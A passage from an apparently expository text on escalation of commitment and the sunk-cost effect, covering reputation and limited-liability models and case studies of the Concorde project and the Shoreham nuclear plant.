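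*Mnemonomics* (2011) offers a different argument, that past spending can substitute for an imperfect memory of a project's prospects, and reports an experiment that gives the theory some support. A board that finds $200 million spent and few records of why might reasonably think that its predecessors had good reasons. However, the predecessors may have been too optimistic, in which case their spending is weak evidence of the project's prospects.

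The same link between spending and expectations also makes the sunk-cost effect harder to find outside the laboratory. As Guenzel (2020) explains in a study of company mergers, people who pay more for something also tend to value it more, so if they keep it longer, either the price they paid or the value they place on it could be the reason.

### Hiding a bad choice

So far, the people deciding have been trying to do what was best for the project's owners. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, show how a manager can knowingly keep the worse project to protect their own reputation.

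In their model, a manager picks one of two projects, only one of which will suit future conditions. Talented managers are more likely to foresee those conditions. A manager who doesn't foresee them picks at random and later learns privately whether the pick was right. If it was wrong, switching is worth the cost. Future employers see only which projects the manager ran and how they turned out.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers foresee the conditions 80% of the time and the others 40%. A manager who switches must have found out late, which happens to 20% of talented managers and 60% of the others, so an employer who sees a switch puts the chance that the manager is talented at 20 in 80, or 25%. If every manager with a bad project switched, the managers who didn't switch would have a 56% chance of being talented. Suppose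 also that employers pay $200,000 to a manager they know is untalented and $400,000 to one they know is talented, with pay in between rising evenly with the chance of talent. Ignoring what they learn from the project's results, they would offer a switcher $250,000 and a non-switcher about $312,000.

A manager who would earn an extra $40,000 by switching projects will therefore keep the bad one. Employers may guess that managers are doing this. If no manager ever switched, employers would learn nothing from a manager's staying and would offer $300,000. That is still $50,000 more than they would offer a switcher, which outweighs the $40,000 gain from switching.

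In the formal model, the manager owns the business and so bears the cost of hiding the mistake. A hired manager bears less of that cost. A manager who receives only a tenth of the project's gains benefits from hiding the mistake, at the shareholders' expense, whenever switching would be worth less than $500,000 to the company.

Continuing protects a manager's reputation only if the bad news is private. If employers could see it too, they would already know that the manager found out late. Kanodia and colleagues also show that managers have little reason to hide a mistake when employers are already nearly sure how good they are, so the temptation is strongest for managers when employers are still unsure of their ability.

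An extension of the model, in which bad news can arrive at several stages, produces a false sunk-cost effect. In the example, if the chances at each stage are independent, a talented manager fails to foresee the conditions at two stages in a row 4% of the time, and an untalented one 36% of the time. A late switch would therefore imply a 10% chance that the manager is talented, compared with 25% for an early switch. Managers become less willing to switch as the project goes on and their spending grows. An observer would see persistence rise with spending, even though no manager cared about the money already spent.

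Concern for reputation can make a manager too quick to change course as well as too slow. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates the importance of new information and changes investments too readily. Later, the manager becomes unwilling to react because large changes would suggest that the earlier judgements were wrong. If this is right, a recently appointed manager should overreact to a warning that a long-serving one plays down.

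### What happens when chief executives leave

Evidence for the reputation models has to be indirect, because managers don't disclose that they are hiding bad news. One source is what companies report after a chief executive leaves.

*Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) extends the model of Kanodia and colleagues by letting the executive resign. A chief executive who learns privately that an investment has failed can keep it going and move to another company before the results come out. Outsiders can't easily tell this executive from one who left for personal reasons. If this happens often, poor results and closures of failing businesses should appear just after unexpected departures.

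They tested this on 3,061 US companies between 1992 and 2018, using news reports to classify 3,596 chief executive departures. Of these, 2,015 were planned successions, 127 followed illness or death, and 1,454 were unplanned, meaning that the chief executive resigned, retired before 60 or lost the job.

In the year of an unplanned departure, a company's return on assets compared with its industry was about 4.3 percentage points lower than its own record would predict. Companies publish these results after the year ends. After a planned succession or an illness, the difference was about 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Companies were also significantly more likely to report newly discontinued operations after an unplanned departure, but not after the other kinds. Poor results that were already public were not clearly linked to departures in the following year.

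The timing fits the model, but there is also a simpler explanation. Directors see internal figures long before the public does, so they may have pushed out a chief executive whose company was doing badly that year. The data don't show whether the departing executive had been warned about a particular project and then put more money into it. Chulkov and Barron mention another possibility, that changing market conditions turned good investments bad. A new chief executive would then close them even though no one had escalated.

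About 13% of the executives who resigned were later in a top job at another company in the sample, compared with about 4% of those who were fired. Most of the re-employed resigners had moved within two years to jobs that paid much more. The model predicts this for people who left in time, but this evidence comes from only about 50 resignations, and successful executives also resign to take better jobs.

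The experimental evidence is more direct but comes from an artificial setting. Chulkov and Barron cite a 2009 laboratory study by Joyce Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia in which giving the manager information that the owner lacked could lead to escalation.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

Shareholders can also benefit from a bad project, because limited liability means they can't lose more than they have invested. Suppose a company has $50 million in cash and owes its lenders $60 million. It could put the $50 million into a failing project with a 20% chance of returning $150 million and an 80% chance of returning nothing. The project would return $30 million on average, for an average loss of $20 million.

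| | Stop and repay what it can | Continue (average) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $0 | $18 million | +$18 million |
| Lenders | $50 million | $12 million | −$38 million |
| Together | $50 million | $30 million | −$20 million |

If the project succeeds, the lenders get their $60 million and the shareholders keep $90 million. If it fails, the shareholders are no worse off than if they had stopped, because they get nothing either way. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It resembles the gamble the manager in the last section took to escape a loss, except that the manager would have lost more money if the gamble failed and these shareholders would not.

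With $150 million in cash and the same debt, the shareholders would keep $90 million by stopping and $70 million on average by continuing, so they would stop. The model therefore predicts that companies will persist more as they get closer to insolvency, and that lenders will try to prevent this by limiting in advance what the borrower can do. When the losses fall on people who never signed a contract, as they could with a dangerous AI system, nobody has written such limits for them.

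### Reasons to honour the past

A few philosophers defend people who continue because of what they have already spent. Doody argues that, as social creatures, we can reasonably care about the story others will tell about us. For example, someone who goes out into a blizzard to use a football ticket hides the fact that buying it turned out badly, and he looks like a more reliable teammate.

This is close to the reputation model, except that Doody considers the concern reasonable. His argument is more persuasive for a $12 ticket than for a public project, where the person whose story improves may not be the person who pays. The signal also loses value if everyone knows why people send it, as it did for the managers who never switched.

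In 1993, Robert Nozick suggested another use for sunk costs. People who hate waste can use that aversion to resist temptation, for example by paying for a year at the gym in January so that they feel obliged to go in March. This helps them if the plan was good, but hurts them if the exercise turns out to be doing damage.

People may also want past sacrifices to have counted for something. A family might pay to publish a dead daughter's unfinished research, even if few people will read it. They would be making a mistake only if they expected to earn the money back. They want her work to be published, and because publication is still in the future, it counts as a benefit under the forward-looking rule. But a minister who finishes a canal so that earlier work won't have been in vain is spending taxpayers' money on a goal they may not share.

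When people have no clear preference between options, it can be rational to keep to an arbitrary choice for the sake of consistency, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue in a paper described by the business school IESE. For example, someone who can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome might take the Paris job with a small bonus. If she then switches to Rome, and later back to Paris without the bonus, each move seems harmless to her, but she ends up worse off than if she had stayed. This is a good reason not to reopen a close decision every month. It stops applying when new evidence makes one option clearly worse, which is when people worry about escalation.

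## Concorde and the cost overruns of megaprojects

When Dawkins and Carlisle first made the comparison with Concorde in 1976, they could only guess why the British government kept paying for the aircraft, because the Cabinet's papers were still secret. Historians have since read many of them. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) reprints several, along with the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers who met at a seminar in 1998. With these sources, historians can examine why Britain continued at each point where it could have stopped.

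### 1962: a treaty with no exit

In 1959, a British government committee recommended building a supersonic airliner. Nick Gardner, who later prepared Concorde's cost estimates for the government, recalled that the committee expected development to cost £75–95 million and airlines to want between 150 and 500 aircraft. By November 1962, when the Cabinet had to decide whether to build it jointly with France, the estimate was £150–170 million, which the two countries would share equally.

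The ministers who had studied the proposal warned the Cabinet that it could not be justified by normal expectations of a return. They thought "substantially less than 170" aircraft might be sold. The state airline BOAC would have preferred not to commit, and the manufacturers wanted public money for almost all the development. The Cabinet therefore understood the commercial prospects fairly well, but went ahead for other reasons. Britain wanted to join the European Common Market, and it feared leaving large airliners to the Americans, who, according to *The Road to Concorde* (2002), had been unwilling to build a supersonic aircraft with Britain. Sir Peter Baldwin, an official who was in the room, remembered the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settling the matter by saying he wouldn't let President de Gaulle do it alone.

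Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde together. The UK government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles, which split the work, the spending and the sales income equally. It sets no limit on costs and has no exit clause. It also has no cancellation penalty, though popular accounts often mention one. If one country withdrew, the other could sue it for losses in the International Court of Justice.

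Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had negotiated most of the deal, once told an official that it had no cancellation clause because you couldn't start something so big with the French by assuming you would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the clause was left out deliberately to bind the French, whom the British expected to back out. Aubrey Jones, who had first suggested the partnership to France in 1959, was tired of the British Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it would find a shared project harder to cancel.

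Concorde's supporters quickly made the project harder to cancel, before anyone knew whether the aircraft would work. Economists would call this lock-in. In July 1962 the draft agreement covered only further studies, on which the Treasury had set a limit of £50,000. By the end of November it covered design and production.

### 1964: the attempt to leave

Within two years the cost estimate had risen well above the original. A June 1964 briefing for Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home, published by the National Archives, put it at £275 million or more and listed unsolved problems with the engine, the operating costs and the sonic boom. That month the Conservative Cabinet decided that withdrawing was not politically practicable.

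Labour won the election in October and tried to withdraw from the project. Ten days after taking office, it announced that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently, and it sent the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, to Paris to explain. According to *A treaty too far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002), the government discovered that the agreement had the full force of a treaty only when it considered the consequences of withdrawing. The French kept open the threat of going to court, and the government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay around £200 million. In January 1965 Jenkins told Parliament that Britain would stand by its obligations.

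Past spending can hardly explain this decision. Britain had spent only about £40 million on Concorde by mid-1966, and less by January 1965, while the possible damages were at least five times as large. In early 1965 the same government cancelled three military aircraft, including the TSR-2 bomber, which Jenkins described as much bigger and much further advanced than Concorde. If ministers had mainly been reluctant to write off money, the TSR-2 should have been the hardest to give up, but unlike Concorde, it was not protected by a treaty.

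The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft had different purposes and the decisions affected each other. Jenkins thought that cancelling all four within six months would have cut the aircraft industry too far, so the loss of the military projects made Concorde less likely to be cancelled.

Nobody knows whether France would have sued. Jenkins later heard strong hints that the French were about to give way. Handel Davies, an engineer close to the French officials, was sure that they, at least, meant to go to court. M. J. Michell, a British civil servant, gathered many years later that France's own lawyers had expected to lose. Jenkins came to believe that a confidential approach could have ended the project quietly, and that the public announcement had pushed the French into defending an aircraft they already doubted.

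### 1966–1969: the price of leaving

Ministers kept looking for a way to withdraw. Sir Philip Jones, who worked on the project from 1967, said that the Cabinet examined it every three to six months. In June 1966 the Cabinet's most senior official, Sir Burke Trend, told the prime minister, Harold Wilson, that the economic case for withdrawing was "stronger than ever". Britain's share of the estimated development cost had reached £185 million, of which £145 million was still unspent, and Trend expected sales to return at most £35 million to the government.

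The obstacle to withdrawal was the damages a court might award. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, warned that Britain might have to pay France the extra cost of finishing the aircraft alone, which was largely Britain's own share of the remaining work. Rising costs usually make stopping a project more attractive because stopping saves more. Here they also made withdrawal more expensive, and Denza remembered the estimate of damages rising with the cost of the plane. In effect, the treaty had committed Britain to much of the spending it could otherwise have avoided by cancelling.

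By January 1968 the Cabinet had figures for each course, all of them future costs to Britain.

| Choice in January 1968 | Future cost to Britain |
|---|---|
| Cancel, and pay no damages | £50 million in charges to British firms |
| Continue until 1969, then leave lawfully | £150 million |
| Continue to the end | about £200 million more than cancelling, before charges and damages |
| Cancel, and pay full damages | £250 million |

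On these figures, cancelling was cheaper than continuing to the end only if the chance of paying full damages was below 75%. The Attorney General said there were no legal grounds for leaving yet, so the chance looked higher than that. But he thought Britain could probably leave safely in 1969 if it was clear by then that the aircraft would not be commercially viable. The Cabinet decided to carry on and to seek France's agreement that going further would depend on a minimum number of firm orders.

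Britain would spend another £100 million for a chance to avoid £200 million in damages. This is a reasonable use of option value, and the comparison leaves out the money already spent. Some ministers objected that the estimates were almost certainly too low, and predicted that in 1969 somebody would still say the technical problems needed only more time and money.

The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* reports that Tony Benn, the minister of technology, praised the aircraft in public while warning the Cabinet that no airline had committed to buying it. France accepted a form of his conditions in 1968, but they did not give Britain a way out in 1969. According to *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019), the Attorney General advised in spring 1969 that leaving carried a "fifty-fifty chance" of unacceptable costs, and Benn recommended postponing the decision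 until the end of the year. On the 1968 figures, even odds would have favoured cancelling, at an average cost of £150 million, but another year's work had since reduced what Britain could save. The prototype had also just flown, which made it harder to argue that the aircraft was a technical failure. FlightGlobal's *RETROSPECTIVE* describes the flight as an influential consideration.

### 1973–1974: no buyers

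By 1967, 16 airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes. The options reserved places in the delivery queue but committed the airlines to very little. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders". Pan American and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, and the rest of the market collapsed.

By early 1974 a joint committee of French and British officials had concluded that the aircraft was commercially unviable. Britain's Conservative government had decided to cancel if France would agree, but it lost power in an election soon afterwards. In July, Wilson, prime minister again, met the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. Ken Binning, who directed the British side of the project, said the two leaders needed 15 minutes to agree to finish the 16 production aircraft already under way. They also agreed to build no more, although the manufacturers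 had proposed 60.

The case for finishing was weaker in 1974 than in 1968, because officials in both countries now accepted that the market had gone. Officials still feared a claim for compensation if Britain left alone, but the two leaders could have cancelled the project together. Binning said they thought the honour of both countries was involved. Henri Perrier, a French engineer on the project, estimated that over 90% of French opinion opposed cancellation. In Britain, the unions pressed Benn, an MP for Bristol, where much of the British work took place. A dislike of waste may have influenced this decision too, since most of the development money had been spent. But with 16 aircraft already authorised, the wish to finish, the jobs and the past spending all favoured the same choice, so it is impossible to tell from the decision which of them mattered.

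Public spending on Concorde eventually passed £1,700 million, about ten times the 1962 estimate, and British taxpayers paid about £880 million of it. Inflation and the fall in the pound account for part of the increase. The only customers were the two national airlines, which ordered a total of nine aircraft. In 1979 the governments gave them the five unsold aircraft. Britain also let its airline write off the price of its Concordes in return for 80% of future surpluses, which never appeared.

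### Does Concorde deserve the fallacy's name?

Britain and France clearly escalated their commitment to Concorde, since they kept funding it for years after their own advisers had told them it would not pay. The evidence that sunk costs were the reason is weak. In the British government papers, ministers argue mainly about the future, including damages for withdrawing, jobs, technology and relations with Europe. The treaty was probably the deciding factor from 1964 to 1968, and politics probably was in 1974.

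Continuing may have been the cheaper choice for Britain in 1968, given its lawyers' advice, but it was a bad choice for the two countries together. Damages would only have moved money from one government to the other, while a joint decision to stop would have saved both the remaining cost. Trend suspected more than once that the French would be glad to end the project if they could blame the British. Britain, meanwhile, was anxious not to appear to be undermining the aircraft, in case that weakened its position in court.

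These sources can't rule out the sunk-cost effect, because most of the evidence is British and a minister who hated the thought of wasting £100 million might have talked about jobs instead. Michell also remembered a constant feeling that all would be well if they could only get over the next hump. That is closer to the overrun trap, in which every new estimate makes finishing look worthwhile, than to a wish to recover past spending. Concorde's estimates kept proving too low, as the trap requires.

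### How often large projects overrun

In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked for the British manufacturer, used the results of other aircraft projects to predict how Concorde would turn out. He expected it to weigh 400,000 pounds and to receive its safety certificate in 1974. It weighed 405,000 pounds and received the certificate about a year later than predicted. Champion said that his estimates, including those for cost, were far closer than any others he knew of. Colleagues called his paper dangerous nonsense, and the managing director told him to tear it up but later changed his mind.

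Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar, has spent much of his career comparing the estimated and final costs of large projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, which he published with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl in 2002, covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. It compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation.

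| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Overruns vary widely around these averages, especially among bridges and tunnels, where a few projects went far over budget and others cost less than planned. Concorde's tenfold cost increase would be extreme in any of these groups, even allowing for inflation.

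The sample wasn't random, because the researchers used the projects for which they could find reliable figures. They argued that this probably made the results look too favorable, since managers are more willing to share figures that flatter them. That is plausible, but newspapers and auditors also produce more records about projects that go badly.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded from the pattern of errors that honest mistakes couldn't explain the low estimates. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, whereas honest mistakes should have made estimates too high about as often as too low. Overruns also hadn't shrunk in 70 years, though forecasters should improve with practice.

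### Optimism or deceit

Flyvbjerg gives two explanations for cost overruns. One is optimism bias, a tendency to expect things to go better than experience justifies. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls both deception, with optimism as self-deception. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg proposes that optimism causes most of the bias in small projects, while deliberate underestimation causes most of it in big ones, which involve more money and political attention.

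Promoters can deliberately underestimate a project's cost so that it is hard to abandon by the time the overrun appears. A promoter seeking approval for a $150 million bridge can say it will cost $100 million and reveal the rest once the piers are standing. By then, finishing may really be the best choice, and the public gets a bridge that nobody would have approved at its true cost.

Concorde fits this only in part. The 1962 Cabinet paper warned that the cost was more likely to rise than fall, so the ministers who approved the project knew they were taking a risk. Champion's story seems to fit better, because his managers had a better forecast and disliked it. But his managing director changed his mind, which suggests that he had been hopeful rather than dishonest.

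Critics have challenged both how overruns are measured and how they are explained. Some, including Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui and Simon Smith in 2014, questioned the starting point for measuring overruns, as the managers of the Danish bridges had done. If a government approves a railway at $1 billion, signs the contract at $1.3 billion and pays $1.4 billion, the overrun is 40% from the approval but about 8% from the contract. The contract is the better baseline for judging the builder, but Flyvbjerg measures from the approval because he is judging the decision to build.

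Another objection is that projects change as they go along. Engineers find bad ground, or politicians ask for more stations. Gardner recalled that on Concorde, extra weight required a bigger wheel, which needed a bulge in the wing. The bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel and a heavier structure to carry it, which in turn required an even bigger wheel.

*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, answers that such changes are common enough for planners to allow for them, so the root cause is the planners' bias. Champion's forecast supports this, since he predicted the weight growth without knowing which part would cause it. But if every surprise counts as something the planners should have expected, no overrun could be evidence against bias.

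Peter Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed the whole account in 2018, calling it "fake news" in the title of their article. Flyvbjerg and 13 colleagues replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, maintaining that bias was the root cause of overruns.

Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013 that overruns can appear even when estimates are unbiased. Suppose a government must choose between two tunnels that would each cost $100 million. Honest engineers estimate each one, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The government picks the tunnel with the lower estimate, which is $80 million three times in four. The tunnels it builds overrun by about 15% on average, even though the estimates for all the tunnels are right on average. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a 45% average overrun, but it could explain part of it. Because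 selection can produce overruns from honest estimates, a pattern of overruns can't prove that anybody lied.

The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in 1967 that low estimates help good projects get started, because planners underestimate their ability to solve difficulties as well as the difficulties themselves. Flyvbjerg replies in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that optimists underestimate costs and also overestimate benefits, so the two errors usually make each other worse. Concorde suffered from both errors. Its cost rose tenfold, and its market shrank from a hoped-for 150 or more aircraft to the two airlines whose governments had built it.

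The most important limit of these figures for studying escalation is that they leave out abandoned projects, which have no final cost, and the owners' reasons for giving up. The data are good evidence that boards should distrust first estimates, but they can't show how often the boards that kept going should have stopped.

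## The Shoreham nuclear plant: completed, then closed without commercial operation

Unlike most abandoned projects, the Shoreham nuclear plant has a final cost. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which supplied electricity to the suburbs east of New York City, spent $5.6 billion on it, ran the reactor at very low power, and then agreed never to operate it commercially. Whereas a treaty had made it expensive for Britain to leave the Concorde project, LILCO's ability to abandon Shoreham depended on the State of New York, which decided how much of the plant's cost the company's customers would repay.

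### From $75 million to $5.6 billion

LILCO's president, John J. Tuomy, announced the plan at the 1965 annual shareholders' meeting, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *U.S. anti-nuclear activists and community members force closure of Shoreham*. *Power of the People*, a history by the local television station News 12, dates the announcement to April 1966. Patrick Halpin, who later headed the government of Suffolk County, where the plant stands, told the station that "this was the future" and that people weren't worrying about a nuclear catastrophe at the time.

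The company also had a sound commercial reason to build. De Bondt and Makhija (1988), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, note that between 1966 and 1972 most people expected regional peak demand for electricity to keep growing by about 7% a year or more. At that rate demand doubles in about ten years, so a utility that built nothing would soon run short.

The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) records how the estimates changed.

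| Year | Size of reactor | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | not yet chosen | $65–75 million | |
| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 megawatts | $560 million | 1977 |
| Final | 820 megawatts | $5.6 billion | |

The final cost was about 75 times the first estimate, made in 1965, when LILCO had only a preliminary plan. It was ten times the estimate from 1973, when the company received its construction permit, an increase similar to Concorde's. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, which was high in those years. The final cost also includes $2 billion in interest and other borrowing costs, which grew with every delay.

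LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal safety requirements that tightened during construction. Newsday's *Nuclear plants not clean energy* puts more of the blame on the company, which enlarged Shoreham, bought land for a second plant at Lloyd Harbor and planned two more at Jamesport that it never built. The Public Service Commission, which sets the state's electricity rates, ruled in December 1985 that management's errors had caused $1.4 billion, or a quarter, of the total cost.

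In March 1979 a reactor overheated at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That June about 18,000 people marched on the Shoreham site, and police made 571 arrests. Because of the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, began to require a workable emergency plan for the people living around a plant before it would grant a licence. This was difficult for Shoreham because the only roads off Long Island run through New York City, so anyone living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape.

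In 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that safe evacuation of the county was impossible, and the county withdrew from LILCO's emergency planning. Major construction ended that year, but the plant's back-up diesel generators, which keep the cooling pumps running in a power cut, failed a test.

LILCO continued with the project, and in 1985 the NRC licensed it to run the reactor at up to 5% of capacity, which it did in August. A month later Hurricane Gloria cut off power across Long Island, and customers were furious at how slowly the company responded. In April 1986 the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the Soviet Union. That July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body with the power to buy LILCO and close Shoreham.

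### What kept the project going

Ross and Staw (1993) studied Shoreham in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* because almost all earlier research on escalation had been about individuals, not organisations. They concluded that the case supported a temporal model of escalation, in which the reasons for continuing a project change over time. They also used it to develop a theory of how escalation ends, since LILCO left the project through a negotiated agreement.

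Staw sorted the reasons for continuing into five classes, which Meyer (2012), in *Project selection and termination*, summarises.

- Project forces include the expected payoff, the alternatives and the cost of closing.
- Psychological forces include optimism, the sunk-cost effect and the wish to justify an earlier choice.
- Social forces include the need to defend a decision to other people.
- Organisational forces come from a company's own policies and procedures.
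- Contextual forces, such as government intervention, come from outside.

The official record of Shoreham fits a model in which these forces act at different times. In the early years, project forces were enough to explain LILCO's commitment without bias, because the company approved the $217 million reactor when it expected electricity demand to double in a decade.

After 1973 the cost estimates kept rising, and the company had to keep finding more money. In theory, funding a project in stages gives a board repeated chances to stop. However, *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour* (Rice, 2010) recounts a 1978 warning by Staw and Ross that staged funding can become one of the most expensive ways to proceed, because decision-makers may prefer committing a little more to accepting an immediate loss.

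Psychological forces should have been at work in this period, but an auditor's report contains little evidence of them. The best candidate is possible wishful thinking in 1985, when the managers believed they would probably get a full operating licence even though the county had withdrawn two years earlier. The NRC did grant the licence in April 1989, but the managers misjudged whether the state would let them use it.

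Social forces plausibly also contributed to the escalation, though their influence is harder to document. After the protests of 1979, cancelling the plant would have meant publicly conceding to its opponents.

By the mid-1980s the project threatened the survival of LILCO, the company building it. LILCO had borrowed billions for a plant that earned nothing, and by the time of the settlement it was close to bankruptcy. A manager who would have cancelled one plant among ten might well hesitate to cancel one that could bankrupt the company.

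The county and the state wanted the plant closed, but federal officials tested LILCO's evacuation plan in 1986 and approved it without the county. The local schools also depended on the plant's taxes. A teacher told the Long Island Press that Shoreham had paid roughly $32 million of the school district's $40 million budget. Federal approval and the schools' dependence on the plant help explain why the company persisted, but one case can't show how much each mattered.

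### Why the company could not simply stop

LILCO owned Shoreham outright, so it had no partner who could sue it for leaving, as France might have sued Britain over Concorde. But LILCO couldn't decide how much of its money it would get back, because an American utility of this kind earns its income through rates that regulators approve. Regulators normally let a utility charge customers for a power plant that serves them, but they may be much less willing to let it charge for one that never opens.

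To see how this affects the choice, suppose regulators let a utility recover 75% of the cost of a plant that opens, the share they eventually allowed for Shoreham, but only 20% (an invented figure) if it never opens. Finishing the plant will cost another $1 billion, and the utility has an even chance of getting a licence.

| Already spent | Expected recovery if it finishes, minus the last $1 billion | Recovery if it stops | Better for the company |
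|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$0.05 billion | $0.2 billion | Stop |
| $3 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion | Finish |

In the second row, finishing the plant brings the total cost to $4 billion. The company recovers $3 billion if it gets the licence and $0.8 billion if it doesn't. The average recovery is $1.9 billion, or $0.9 billion after paying for the last stage.

Unlike in the case of the bus company with the failing ticketing system, past spending reverses the choice here. The managers look only at future income, but regulators base that income on what the company has already spent. As with the managers who hid a bad choice, these managers would be more likely to persist as spending rose, even without any sunk-cost effect.

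Customers, by contrast, gain nothing from the larger bill, so for them finishing makes sense only if the electricity is worth more than the cost of completing and running the plant. Taxpayers also have a stake because, as De Bondt and Makhija point out, a private utility that abandons a plant can write off the cost against its taxable income. LILCO's shareholders could deduct over $780 million in this way for the costs that the state made them absorb.

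### Who could block the plant, and what they paid

No single public body could easily close Shoreham. Four of them each controlled something LILCO needed.

| Public body | What it controlled | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Suffolk County | Its own part in an evacuation | Withdrew in 1983 |
| NRC (federal) | The operating licence | Granted it in April 1989 |
| Public Service Commission (state) | The rates customers paid | Refused LILCO $1.4 billion in 1985 and approved the settlement in 1989 |
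| LIPA (state) | Power to buy LILCO, by compulsory purchase if necessary | Made three offers in 1988, which LILCO rejected |

The county's refusal caused years of delay, but the NRC eventually granted the licence anyway. The state had a stronger position because, although it couldn't overrule the NRC on reactor safety, it controlled the company's income. Even a licensed plant would be worth little to the company if the state didn't let it charge customers enough to pay for it.

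LIPA's threat to buy LILCO added to the pressure on the company. LIPA offered $8.75 a share in March 1988, $10 in April and $12 in May. Several studies had predicted that public ownership would lower electricity rates, although LILCO's study predicted it would raise them by about 6%. But a hostile takeover would have been slow and expensive. Analysts at the state's Department of Public Service warned that LIPA might have to issue at least $8 billion in bonds and could owe almost $1 billion in deferred taxes. They argued that customers would do better if the state reached an agreement with LILCO and restored it to financial health.

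Governor Mario Cuomo negotiated a first agreement with LILCO in 1988 and a final one in 1989. LILCO promised never to operate Shoreham as a nuclear plant and to hand it over to LIPA for dismantling. In return, the state agreed to settle some lawsuits and let LILCO raise its rates enough to recover financially. The NRC issued the full-power licence in April 1989, and LILCO's board and shareholders approved the settlement in June. LILCO held a licence for a finished reactor it had promised not to run until the NRC agreed in February 1992 to transfer the licence to LIPA.

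The settlement turned $4.2 billion of Shoreham's cost into a regulatory asset, a sum the company may collect from customers over many years, even though the plant would not operate. This removed LILCO's main reason to keep fighting. In the example above, if regulators allowed 75% whether or not the plant opened, a company that had spent $3 billion would recover $2.25 billion by stopping. Finishing would leave it $2 billion, because it would recover only 75 cents of each further dollar it spent. By 1989 LILCO had already built the plant, so it was giving up only the chance to run it, which it no longer needed to do to be repaid.

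Customers paid most of the cost. The approved rate increases between February 1989 and December 1993 add up to about 31%. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for $424, or 32%, of the average household's electricity bill and $3,735 of the average business's. That summer LILCO charged 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest rate in the country and almost twice the national average.

Shareholders absorbed the $1.4 billion that the Public Service Commission had refused to let LILCO charge to customers. They also went without dividends for five years, a loss LILCO valued at about $1 billion. Many Long Islanders still called the settlement a sweetheart deal, because customers were paying for decisions that managers had made. Company officials replied that Shoreham had led to a major shake-up in LILCO's management.

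### Was it irrational to finish?

Whether Shoreham looked like a good investment depends on the date. In 1973 the expected growth in demand made the plant look worthwhile. De Bondt and Makhija are right to ask whether nuclear projects that failed were already bad investments when companies approved them, since a bad result isn't enough to show that they were.

By 1983 the case for continuing was much weaker. The county had withdrawn, the generators had failed, and the cost was several times the 1973 estimate. But the plant was nearly complete, so stopping would have saved little of that cost. If LILCO expected regulators to be much more generous about a working plant than an abandoned one, finishing was a reasonable gamble for its shareholders.

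Continuing to build in order to learn more is a weaker defence. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), Pindyck uses the decision to start or continue building a nuclear plant in the 1980s as his example. He separates technical uncertainty, which disappears only as the work proceeds, from uncertainty about costs that change for reasons outside the company's control. Building to learn makes sense only for the first kind. LILCO blamed most of its overrun on changing federal requirements, which would have changed whether or not it kept building. If LILCO was right, it had a reason to wait for the rules to settle, though waiting would have been expensive because it had already borrowed so much.

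The low-power test of August 1985 is the hardest decision to defend. It could show whether the reactor worked, but the main uncertainty was whether the authorities would let LILCO run the plant, which the test did not resolve. The test also made the plant radioactive and therefore more expensive to abandon. Dismantling Shoreham later cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the contaminated fuel cost another $115 million. LILCO could have avoided most of this expense by settling before the test.

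LILCO's officials said they had expected a full licence and that further delay would only have added to the cost. That was a fair argument if the licence was the last obstacle, but four months after the test, the Public Service Commission refused to let the company recover a quarter of its costs, so the state was already at least as serious a problem as the county.

The company may also have thought that a tested reactor would strengthen its position in negotiations, but there is no direct evidence of this. If that was the reason, the test helped shareholders at the expense of the customers, who later paid for the cleanup.

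### Was it a mistake to close it?

Supporters of Shoreham argue that it would have worked well if politics hadn't stopped it. The New American, a conservative magazine, compares it with Millstone 1 in Connecticut, a similar reactor that started commercial operation in January 1971 and ran until 1995. According to the magazine, Millstone 1 was the best-performing reactor of its type in the world in three years and caused no injuries or deaths.

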